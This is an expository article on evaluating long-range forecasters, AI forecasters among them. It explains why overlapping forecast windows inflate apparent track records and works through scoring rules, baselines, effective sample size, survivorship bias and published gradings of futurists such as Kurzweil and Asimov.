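# Judging Long-Range AI Forecasters from Overlapping Forecast Windows

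## Forecast windows, scores and the problem of overlap

A long-range forecast is a claim, usually with a probability attached, about what will be true several years from now. Judging a forecaster's skill requires a track record of past forecasts old enough to check against events. Long-range records look bigger than they are, because the forecasts overlap. A forecaster who looks ten years ahead and makes a new forecast every year soon has dozens of them, but most cover the same stretch of history.

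Overlap matters in AI forecasting because governments and companies plan around forecasts of what AI will do in ten years or more. Forecasters revise these forecasts often, so they can produce many within one or two decades. Anyone who judges the length of a forecaster's record by the number of forecasts, rather than the years they cover, will trust or dismiss that forecaster on far less evidence than there seems to be.

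### Origin, horizon and window

The forecast origin is the date a forecast is made. The horizon is the length of time from the origin to the date the forecast is checked, and the forecast window is the period between those two dates. A forecast made at the start of 2010 that something will happen by the end of 2019 has an origin in January 2010, a horizon of ten years, and a window that runs from 2010 through 2019.

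Evaluators rarely rely on a single origin. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin*, a guide to forecasting software, that an outlier or a sudden shift in the data can make a poor model beat a better one over any one window. Evaluators can instead move the origin forward step by step and make a new forecast each time. In Svetunkov's example, the series has 25 observations, and a model forecasts three steps ahead from eight successive origins, starting at observation 15. All eight windows fall within the last ten observations, which have room for only three non-overlapping windows.

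Forecast windows overlap if they share any years and are disjoint if they share none. In a constructed example with fifty years of history, forecaster A makes a ten-year forecast at the start of every year for which the full window can be checked. The first window covers years 1 to 10, the second covers years 2 to 11, and the last covers years 41 to 50. This gives 50 − 10 + 1 = 41 overlapping windows, of which at most five are disjoint from one another.

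Each ten-year window starts one year after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share nine years. The first and second windows, for example, both include years 2 to 10. Windows whose origins are five years apart share five years, and windows stop overlapping only when their origins are at least ten years apart. Year 25 falls in ten windows, those with origins from year 16 to year 25, so a financial crash in year 25 that happens to favour A can do so in all ten. The 41 windows add up to 410 window-years but cover only 50 actual years.

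Overlap can make outcomes in neighbouring windows strongly correlated. Suppose a quantity changes each year by a random amount, and the yearly changes are independent with equal variance. Ten-year windows that start k years apart share 10 − k of these changes, so the correlation between their ten-year totals is (10 − k)/10, or 0.9 for windows that start one year apart. Score differences need not follow this pattern exactly, because they also depend on the forecasts. But a forecaster whose opinion barely changes from one January to the next will get similar scores on both forecasts.

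### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. His 1950 paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved to match the definition used here.

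The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For the 80% forecast it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not, and numbers closer to zero are better. The two scores differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.998, which are almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who gave the event no chance gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and later successes cannot raise their average.

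Good Judgment Open and Metaculus are websites that collect probability forecasts from the public. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Some authors treat a score as a reward, so higher is better, but most of the recent literature treats it as a penalty, so lower is better. The score difference avoids this confusion because it measures how much better one forecaster did than a rival or a baseline on the same forecast, so a positive number always favours the forecaster being judged.

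Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule strictly proper. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance but states probability p, the expected Brier score is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p², where lower is better. This is smallest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. Stating 100% would raise it to 0.20.

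Another rule that looks just as sensible scores a forecast by the probability it gave to whatever happened. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and reports p, the expected score is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. This is highest at p = 100%, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery prove the matching result for forecasts of continuous quantities. A track record scored with this rule would not separate skill from exaggeration.

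### Why skill means beating a baseline

A good score alone is weak evidence of skill, because some questions are easy. If an event happens in 2% of cases, someone who knows only that rate and always answers 2% will average a Brier score of about 0.02. Skill is therefore measured against a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or the past base rate.

In 1950, Brier compared ten actual rain forecasts with a constant forecast. The ten forecasts scored 0.19 on the old 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Nobody could have known that rate beforehand, so Brier also gave the score for a rate of 20%, which one might have taken from past climate. It was 0.44. The fair baseline for a long-range forecaster is likewise a rule that somebody could have applied at the forecast origin, with what people knew then.

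Two forecasters have to answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations depend on both the forecaster's performance and how predictable the situations were. A forecaster scored on a quiet decade may outscore a better one scored on a turbulent decade.

Meteorologists often turn the comparison into a skill score, which is the forecaster's average score minus the baseline's, divided by a perfect score minus the baseline's. Brier's rain forecasts have a skill score of (0.19 − 0.42)/(0 − 0.42), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline and a negative number is worse. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores of this kind are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster may gain by stating probabilities that differ from what they believe. For the Brier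 version, the gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but five decades of data provide few independent long-range forecasts. The plain score difference avoids this problem. The forecaster can't change the baseline's score, so after it is subtracted, they still do best by stating the probabilities they believe.

In the constructed case, A's score differences against the baseline in the five disjoint windows are as follows, in units of the logarithmic score.

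| Disjoint window | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 0.30 |
| Years 11 to 20 | 0.10 |
| Years 21 to 30 | 0.25 |
| Years 31 to 40 | −0.05 |
| Years 41 to 50 | 0.20 |

A difference of 0.30 means that A gave the actual outcome about 1.35 times the probability the baseline did, since e^0.30 ≈ 1.35. A did slightly worse than the baseline in the fourth decade. The five differences have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.139 (the typical distance of a value from the mean).

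### Standard error, p-value, false-alarm rate and power

A's average advantage of 0.16 could be skill or luck. The standard error measures how much such an average would vary if history could run again. For independent observations, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example with 36 people whose blood sugar has a standard deviation of 30, so the standard error is 30/√36 = 5. When Habibzadeh imagined repeating the study 10,000 times, the averages had a standard deviation of 5.01. The formula depends on having 36 different people. A doctor who tested the same five people repeatedly would collect many readings but learn little more about the population.

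Dividing an average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which is the number of standard errors between the average and zero. A large t-statistic goes with a small p-value. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For A, the model would include the hypothesis that A and the baseline are equally good on average. The p-value is not the probability that this hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misinterpreting p-values is widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

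Overlapping windows can also make p-values misleading. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption in the model. A very small p-value means that the data would be surprising if all the assumptions held, but it doesn't show which of them failed. One of those assumptions is independence, so if overlap makes the scores dependent, a tiny p-value may have nothing to do with skill.

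Testers usually fix a threshold in advance, often 5%, and declare a difference in skill when the p-value falls below it. The false-alarm rate is how often a test finds a difference when there is none. With a 5% threshold, someone who tests 200 forecasters exactly as good as the baseline should expect about ten false alarms if the test's assumptions hold. This is a long-run rate, as Greenland and colleagues insist, so it doesn't show whether a particular alarm is false.

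Power is how often a test finds a difference in skill that exists, and it depends on the size of the difference and the amount of data. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will detect it only 64% of the time, and about a third of the time they will seem to conflict. A test on a short record usually has much less than 80% power, so a skilled forecaster can easily fail it.

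### The naive mistake

Suppose someone has all 41 of A's score differences, and that they have the same mean and spread as the five in the table. Putting 41 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.139/√41, or 0.022, and a t-statistic of about 7.4. If the 41 windows were independent, a result that extreme would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tries. With the five disjoint windows, the standard error is 0.062 and the t-statistic is about 2.6, which falls just short of the usual threshold for so few observations.

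The t-statistics of 7.4 and 2.6 differ by a factor of the square root of 41/5, which comes entirely from the number of windows counted, not from A's performance. The mistake is clearer if A forecasts every month instead of every year. A ten-year forecast then has 481 monthly origins in fifty years, and the naive t-statistic rises to 25 with the same mean and spread.

| Windows counted as independent | Standard error | t-statistic |
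|---|---|---|
| 5 (disjoint) | 0.062 | 2.6 |
| 41 (one every year) | 0.022 | 7.4 |
| 481 (one every month) | 0.006 | 25 |

Overlapping windows can still help with some estimates, provided the analyst allows for the dependence between them. *Calibration of VaR models with overlapping data*, an actuarial paper on estimating the risk of large losses, finds that for some statistical models overlapping data, once corrected for bias, give estimates about as unbiased as those from disjoint data, with significantly smaller errors. For more complex models, the published corrections did not remove the bias. Overlapping windows help much less with an average such as A's 0.16, because its effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average, stays close to the number of separate decades.

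## Assemble the whole record before scoring it

Calculating the 41 score differences for forecaster A required a tidy record. Every January, A wrote down a probability for something that anyone could check ten years later, and somebody applied a baseline to the same question. Real long-range records are rarely this tidy. Before computing any statistic, an evaluator has to establish the full list of forecasts the person made and, for each one, its date, an outcome that a stranger could check, a probability, and a baseline that somebody could have stated at the time.

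Muehlhauser (2019) wrote *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more, found a few studies that graded large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned another, but he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Four of his seven reasons are gaps in the record itself: vague wording, no data to check against, no probabilities and no baseline. The other three are weak incentives for accuracy, no way to tell what made some forecasts better than others, and doubtful relevance to the forecasts his organisation makes.

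### The full list, with dates

Missing forecasts tend to inflate a forecaster's score because the ones that survive are usually the good ones. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a blog post that grades well-known futurists, Luu (2022) points out that someone with a 4% hit rate who makes 500 predictions still has 20 successes to advertise, and hardly anyone will read through the other 480. Patrick Dixon, a business futurist, wrote a book of predictions in 1998 and in 2015 listed the trends that had supported it. Luu notes that Dixon left out the failures, such as a prediction that small, mostly family-owned firms would create most new wealth.

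A count of hits with no count of misses is a warning sign, especially when the forecaster supplies it. The team behind the annual State of AI Report, by contrast, publishes a grade for each of its 69 year-ahead forecasts since 2018, including 23 misses. An evaluator who can't recover the full record can still sample forecasts by a rule that ignores their outcomes. To avoid cherry-picking, Luu read a book by the physicist Michio Kaku from the first page to somewhere in the middle and graded the checkable predictions in that stretch.

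A forecast also needs an origin and a due date, or it can never fail. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years people's remaining life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". An evaluator who looks only at the latest version sees a forecast that is still open. If the evaluator enters each version separately, with its own origin, the record shows one failed forecast and one newer one.

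### An outcome that someone can check

Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone with the measurements can grade. He contrasts it with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which gives no indication of how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This came true in quite different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

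An evaluator can detect vague wording by having two people grade the same forecasts separately and checking where they disagree. Even the number of forecasts in a text can be uncertain. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, asked two older language models to extract the predictions from a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. One model found 6 to 17 predictions, depending on the run, and the other found 12 to 17. Human readers had found 14. In a typical run, ten predictions matched one of theirs, and seven of those ten received the same grade.

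Muehlhauser's second reason was that even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which he commissioned, found two sources for the true figure, but they disagreed substantially and one counted from age 15. The study started with 769 forecasts from 16 old documents and judged 761 specific enough to assess, but the researchers could verify only 435 of those, or 57%. The rest dropped out for lack of time or evidence, and they may not have resembled the ones that stayed. Events that happened probably leave more evidence than events that didn't, in which case the verified sample makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Naming the data source when making the forecast removes most of this problem.

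### A probability

A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very badly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. Muehlhauser found that most long-range forecasting exercises either give no degree of confidence or use words such as "likely", which people interpret very differently.

Muehlhauser's earlier *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) shows how much depends on assembling the whole record. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts grade each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") and averaged the grades. Muehlhauser counts an item as accurate if its average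 was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 were. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion in favour of every item, and that they probably shared 90 to 95% of those opinions. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to come true. On that reading, if each item is treated as a 90% forecast, their 45% hit rate gives an average Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. This is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

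On a kinder reading, the "great likelihood" they gave most items meant a probability as low as 65%. The score is then 0.29, which is much better but still worse than assigning 50% to every item. Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That means 17% to 83%, so the main list should be above 83%. An evaluator shouldn't have to infer a probability from a neighbouring list fifty years later, and a different inference gives a different score.

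### A baseline from the time

Muehlhauser's fourth reason was that he could seldom tell how hard the forecasts had been. His example of an easy one is "in 10 years, world population will be larger than 5 billion". The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 public bets, which Luu attributes mostly to conservative predictions and to taking the safe side of bets that other people should never have offered. Bets at least preserve a baseline, because the odds record what both sides would accept at the time. Caplan made one of his bets at odds of 1 to 100, so winning it is weak evidence of skill. Most of the others were at even money, so they are stronger evidence.

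For ordinary forecasts, Muehlhauser suggests getting a baseline by polling broadly educated people when the forecast is made, or by extending the existing trend in a straight line. If neither is available, a random guess can sometimes serve as the baseline. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave the experts in his forecasting study fixed sets of answers, so he knew that a guesser would be right half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. Old long-range forecasts rarely come with a set of possible answers. Mullins still compared them with an "uninformed guess" and reported that forecasts at every horizon beat it, but Muehlhauser did not find that comparison convincing.

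The same gap makes the list in *The Year 2000* hard to interpret. Albright found that about 80% of its forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half overall. Kahn and Wiener may have understood computers unusually well, or optimists may have generally been right about computing. A poll from 1967 would help decide between these explanations, but nobody took one. An evaluator who sets a baseline today knows how things turned out and would find it hard to keep that knowledge out of the baseline.

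### Incentives, causes and relevance

A record with all five items can still be of little use for learning how to forecast. Muehlhauser doubted that many of the old forecasters had tried hard to be accurate, because most exercises had no concrete plan to check the results. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous exercises ever checked them. Few exercises were tournaments in which several people answered the same questions, and some that planned to keep score used a scoring rule that did not reward honest probabilities.

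Mullins found that forecasts from trend analysis were more accurate than those from expert opinion. But nobody had assigned questions to methods at random, so the trend analysts may have been more accurate only because they had easier questions.

The last reason concerned the relevance of Tetlock's study, which avoided most of the other problems. Tetlock chose his questions carefully to have clear wording and usable base rates, while Muehlhauser's colleagues write forecasts quickly as they fill in grant paperwork, often about events with no base rate. Muehlhauser thought this pointed to lower accuracy than Tetlock measured, although his colleagues also had advantages, such as calibration training and knowledge of Tetlock's results.

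### Why two evaluations of past futurists disagree

In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether past thinkers had been so bad at predicting the future that people should ignore long-range arguments about AI. He commissioned Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky (2022) stated his conclusion in the title, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Leech (2022), in Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, agreed that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Three months later Luu published grades of 7% for Kurzweil, 3% for Kaku and 10% for Dixon. Most of the others were too vague or too far ahead to score.

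Part of the gap comes from the treatment of near misses. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky's percentages leave out the third group. Luu leaves out ambiguous predictions but counts near misses as misses. We can use Karnofsky's counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead to bound how much this matters.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the third group | Hit rate with the third group as misses |
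|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Even if all 69 doubtful cases were near misses, the combined rate would fall only from 44% to 37%. That is still far above Luu's figures for Kurzweil and Kaku, and Luu accepts that the three writers did much better than the futurists.

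Luu also disputes what Arb counted as a prediction. Arb marked as right a statement that something "may well" happen, which Luu would have thrown out because no outcome could refute it. Luu also declined to score statements that a trend already under way would become more important. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions are about technology, have a definite date and seemed hard at the time. Eleven of those were right, seven were wrong and seven fell into the doubtful group.

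A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how strictly the grader reads the forecasts. Luu graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Reading them exactly as written, Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or 50%. Giving credit for getting the direction right raised the score to between 7 and 8, or at most 89%. Luu used the strict reading for the futurists.

Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about Kurzweil's accuracy, which his business associate Peter Diamandis had put at 86%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found 4 of 59 predictions correct. Karnofsky relied on volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, which Stuart Armstrong collected on the web forum LessWrong. Of all the votes, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objects that this total means little because volunteers chose which predictions to rate. He averages the votes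 on each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 predictions then round to "true".

Luu is right about the vote total, but averaging is also biased, because it pulls contested predictions towards the middle of the scale. By the same method, only 32 of the 105 predictions count as "false" and 70 count as neither true nor false, so the 3% figure is too harsh if readers take it to mean that the other 97% failed.

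None of this settles whether the forecasters had skill, because neither side had probabilities or a baseline. Karnofsky says that there was no clear benchmark and that he judged by eye how hard the predictions had been. He also notes that interesting predictions repeatedly show hit rates of 40 to 50%. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions it examined had come true or were on the way to doing so, and that specific expertise made no difference. But similar hit rates may only reflect how boldly people like to predict. Kurzweil's few successes on Luu's list tended to be dull, such as the economy not collapsing. Luu's strict reading is the better starting point for judging skill because it depends less on the grader's goodwill. It should apply equally to the baseline, which would also lose points for near misses.

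### How many perfect records luck produces

Karnofsky and Luu also started from different lists of people, and how a forecaster gets onto a list can matter as much as the grading. Suppose 1,000 people each answer one yes-or-no question about each of five non-overlapping decades by tossing a coin. Each person has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right, so about 31 will finish with a perfect fifty-year record despite having no skill. Publishers and journalists who look for people with remarkable records will find some of these 31 and overlook the other 969.

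A perfect record is still weak evidence of skill when a few of the forecasters are skilled. If 10 of the 1,000 are skilled enough to get each question right 80% of the time, on average 3.3 of them will have perfect records (10 × 0.8⁵), alongside 30.9 of the 990 guessers. Someone picked at random from those with perfect records has about a one in ten chance of being skilled. Their sixth forecast has about a 53% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a guesser.

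Among real forecasters, fame may favor poor judgment as well as luck. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, a paper that combines a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts from the Wall Street Journal, argues that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who predicts a crash every year will catch every crash and be wrong in all the other years. In a Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Jerker Denrell described an analyst who had called six unusual events, more than anyone else, but had the lowest overall accuracy. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the other experts. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes Sung Won Sohn, who was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation but had ranked 43rd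 and 49th out of 55 forecasters in the previous two periods. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Tetlock found that political experts sought out by the media did worse than their less famous colleagues.

The remedy is to list the forecasters before looking at anyone's results, and then to report on all of them. A guesser named in advance has a 3% chance of getting all five forecasts right. The chance that at least one guesser does so is 27% in a list of ten and 96% in a list of a hundred. The evaluator therefore needs the length of the list to judge how surprising its best record is. Without a list, nobody knows how many forecasters the one on the book cover was chosen from.

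Karnofsky and Luu both tried to follow this rule. Karnofsky remembered that people talk about the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for the phrase and took whoever came up. All three were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which was also independent of Luu's grading, but people get onto that list by being known for their predictions. If Denrell is right about who becomes known, the list will contain a disproportionate number of bold and inaccurate forecasters, which could explain part of the gap between the two verdicts.

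Luu was less careful with the accurate forecasters, such as Yegge, whom he picked from memory for contrast, and he admits that this invites survivorship bias. He defends including Yegge because Yegge's predictions stayed accurate after Luu first noticed them. An evaluator can likewise judge anyone already famous by scoring only the forecasts they made after the ones that made them famous. This is slow when each forecast covers ten years. If A first attracts attention at the end of year 50 because of the five decades in the table, the first new window closes in year 60, and the evaluator then has only one new result.

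## Count how many independent periods the record holds

An evaluator can calculate the effective sample size of forecaster A's 41 overlapping windows from the correlations between their scores. The result is usually between four and seven, depending on what the evaluator averages and how often A and the rival swap sides.

### From correlation to a count

If two scores each have variance v and their correlation is r, their average has variance v(1 + r)/2. This is v/2 if the scores are independent, but 0.95v if r is 0.9, as it can be for windows that start a year apart. The average of N independent scores has variance v/N, so a pair with r = 0.9 is equivalent to 1/0.95, or about 1.05, independent scores.

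The same reasoning works for n scores. The variance of their sum consists of n variances plus two covariances for every pair. There are n − 1 pairs one step apart, n − 2 pairs two steps apart, and n − j pairs j steps apart. If r(j) is the autocorrelation at lag j, meaning the correlation between scores j steps apart, the variance of the average is

v × [n + 2 Σ (n − j) r(j)] / n²

where the sum runs over the lags from 1 to n − 1. Setting this equal to v/N and solving for N gives

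effective sample size = n² / [n + 2 Σ (n − j) r(j)]

Zięba and Ramza write the same formula for correlated measurements, with the numerator and denominator divided by n. It gives n if the scores are all independent and 1 if they are all identical. It assumes that every score has the same variance and that the correlation between two scores depends only on how far apart they are. Both assumptions are only roughly true of a history with quiet and turbulent eras.

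### Why 41 windows are worth about 4.5

Suppose each year brings an independent shock of equal variance, and the score difference in a window rises in proportion to the sum of that window's shocks. The score differences then have the same correlations as the ten-year totals described earlier. For h-year windows with origins j years apart, the correlation is 1 − j/h, which reaches zero when the windows no longer overlap.

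Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, proves the equivalent result for trailing averages of monthly investment returns. Two 36-month averages taken a month apart have a correlation of 35/36, or 0.97, even when next month's return is unpredictable. The same effect produces streaks in a forecaster's record, so ten good scores in a row may come from a single good stretch of history. If A had no skill and the score differences followed a normal distribution, A would still have about an 86% chance of finishing on the same side of the baseline as in the previous window.

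In A's record, 40 pairs of windows are one year apart, with a correlation of 0.9. There are 39 pairs two years apart, with a correlation of 0.8, and so on down to 32 pairs nine years apart, with a correlation of 0.1. Each number of pairs times its correlation, summed over all nine gaps, is 168. The effective sample size is therefore 41²/(41 + 2 × 168), or 1,681/377, which is about 4.5.

The plain average of all 41 windows has a standard error only about 6% larger than the average of the five disjoint windows among them. It is less precise because overlap gives the years unequal weight. Year 1 falls in one window, year 2 in two, and each year from 10 to 41 in ten, after which the number declines to one again for year 50. Year 25 therefore gets ten times the weight of year 1. The five disjoint windows weight all fifty years equally, which is the most precise way to average independent shocks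 of equal variance. Zięba and Ramza note more generally that the plain average of autocorrelated data remains unbiased but is no longer the most precise linear estimate.

Overlapping windows change the weights on the same fifty years but add no new years. Britten-Jones, Neuberger and Nolte (2011) prove a version of this in *Improved Inference in Regression with Overlapping Observations* for regressions that fit a line to predict long-period returns from another variable. An analyst can replace the overlapping long-period returns with the original single-period returns, transform the predictor to match, and get exactly the same coefficients.

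More frequent forecasts don't help either. If A forecasts every month, the 481 overlapping windows are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, slightly fewer than for the 41 yearly windows. Only a longer record adds much, and each further year adds one yearly window but only about a tenth of an independent one. A would need roughly three centuries of forecasts to have the equivalent of 30 independent windows.

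Dependence also lowers the estimated spread of the scores, because overlapping windows resemble one another and their scores lie closer to their own average than independent scores would. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, explains that the standard variance formula is inadequate here and traces a corrected one to Bayley and Hammersley. The correction multiplies the usual variance by (n − 1)/n and by N/(N − 1), where n is the number of scores and N is the effective sample size.

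For A's 41 windows, the correction multiplies the variance by 1.26, which raises the standard deviation from 0.139 to 0.156. Dividing by the square root of the effective sample size, 4.46, gives a standard error of 0.074, more than three times the naive 0.022. A's average advantage of 0.16 is therefore 2.2 standard errors above zero instead of 7.4.

### Squared errors and extreme losses

The figure of 4.5 applies to a score that changes in proportion to the outcome, which a single forecaster's average squared error does not. If A's errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the squares of two errors with correlation r have correlation r². The autocorrelation at lag j is then (1 − j/h)², so neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.9, and windows five years apart have 0.25 instead of 0.5. The weighted sum falls from 168 to 108.6, and the 41 windows are equivalent to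 about 6.5 independent ones.

Overlapping windows give at most 50% more information about a forecaster's average squared error than disjoint ones, however often the forecaster makes a forecast. In a long record of n windows, each h years long and starting a year apart, the effective sample size for a score proportional to the outcome is about n/h, which is roughly the number of disjoint windows. For squared errors it is about n divided by (2h² + 1)/(3h), which is close to 1.5n/h.

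The gain shrinks if the errors are not centred on zero or if a few large shocks dominate. A crash in year 25 can produce a large squared error in all ten windows that contain it, which pushes the autocorrelation back towards 1 − j/h.

Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026), in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios*, found a larger gain for expected shortfall, which banks use to measure extreme losses. It is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, here 2.5%. They simulated 250 overlapping ten-day profits and losses, which cover roughly 25 independent ten-day blocks. With normally distributed returns, the usual estimate of expected shortfall was as precise as one from about 57 independent observations. By the formulas above, the same 250 values would be equivalent to about 25 independent observations for an average and 38 for an average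 squared error.

But 57 measures only precision. The overlapping data also understated the losses, by 6.7% on average for the same estimator with normal returns and by more with heavier-tailed returns. A short forecasting record is likely to understate a forecaster's worst mistakes too, because a few decades may not include a really bad one.

### Forecasters who always disagree in the same direction

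Evaluators usually want to compare two forecasters, and the size of the gain from overlap then depends on how their disagreement changes over time. Suppose A forecasts f, a rival forecasts g and the outcome is y. Under squared error, the score difference in A's favour is

(y − g)² − (y − f)² = 2(f − g)(y − m)

where m is the midpoint between the two forecasts. The y² terms cancel, so the score difference is the gap between the forecasts multiplied by a linear function of the outcome. The 50% gain for squared errors came from those cancelled terms.

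For example, suppose that every January A forecasts 20% growth over the next decade and the rival forecasts 16%. The score difference is 8(y − 18), where y is actual growth in per cent, so A wins only the windows in which growth exceeds 18%. Averaged over all the windows, A's advantage is eight times the difference between average growth and 18%. The comparison of their 82 forecasts therefore depends only on whether growth averaged more or less than 18%. The 41 windows provide about 4.5 independent observations of that average, so the overlapping windows add no information beyond the five disjoint ones.

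Overlapping windows help when the forecasters take turns giving the higher forecast. If the gap between their forecasts doesn't depend on the surprises in the outcomes, and the outcomes fall on average midway between the two forecasts, the autocorrelation of the score difference is the autocorrelation of the gap multiplied by 1 − j/h. The table applies this to the 41 windows. In the middle rows, the gap's correlation falls by the same factor each year, so a correlation of 0.5 after one year becomes 0.25 after two.

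| Gap between the two forecasts | Independent windows that the 41 are worth |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 4.5 |
| Correlation of 0.9 from one year to the next | 6.0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next | 16 |
| Independent every year, and equally likely to favour either side | 41 |

In the last row, the windows overlap as much as before, but the crash in year 25 helps A in some of the ten windows that contain it and hurts A in others, so A's scores in those windows are no more alike than scores from different decades.

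Long-range forecasters seldom behave like that. Someone who expects faster technological progress than the rival this January will probably expect it next January too. The correlations in the table depend on both the sign and the size of the gap between the forecasts, so small random changes of opinion make little difference. If A's forecast is on average 4 points above the rival's, and the gap varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 41 windows count as only 4.7 independent ones.

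The algebra is similar for the yes-or-no questions that A answered. If both forecasters keep their probabilities fixed, the difference in their Brier or logarithmic scores has one value when the event happens and another when it doesn't, so it has the same autocorrelation as the event. If the question is whether a decade's total will exceed its median, and shocks are normal, neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.71 and the 41 windows are equivalent to about 6.0 independent ones. If the question is whether at least one crash will happen in a decade, with a 5% chance each year, the correlation is 0.88 and the 41 windows are equivalent to just under five independent ones.

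### Shiller's 17 new points

Economists had the same problem predicting the stock market over long horizons. Robert Shiller compares share prices with the average of the past ten years' earnings. When this ratio has been high, returns over the following decade have tended to be low. In the 2015 edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, Shiller updated his chart of the ratio against later ten-year returns. He added the starting years 1987 to 2003 and counted them as 17 new points on top of the previous 106.

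At most two of those 17 returns can come from windows that don't overlap, such as 1987 to 1997 and 1997 to 2007. The returns from January 2003 and January 2004 would share nine of their ten years. The ratio also barely changes in a year, because nine of its ten years of earnings stay the same. Neighbouring points therefore land close together on the chart, which can make a few decades of history look like more evidence than they are.

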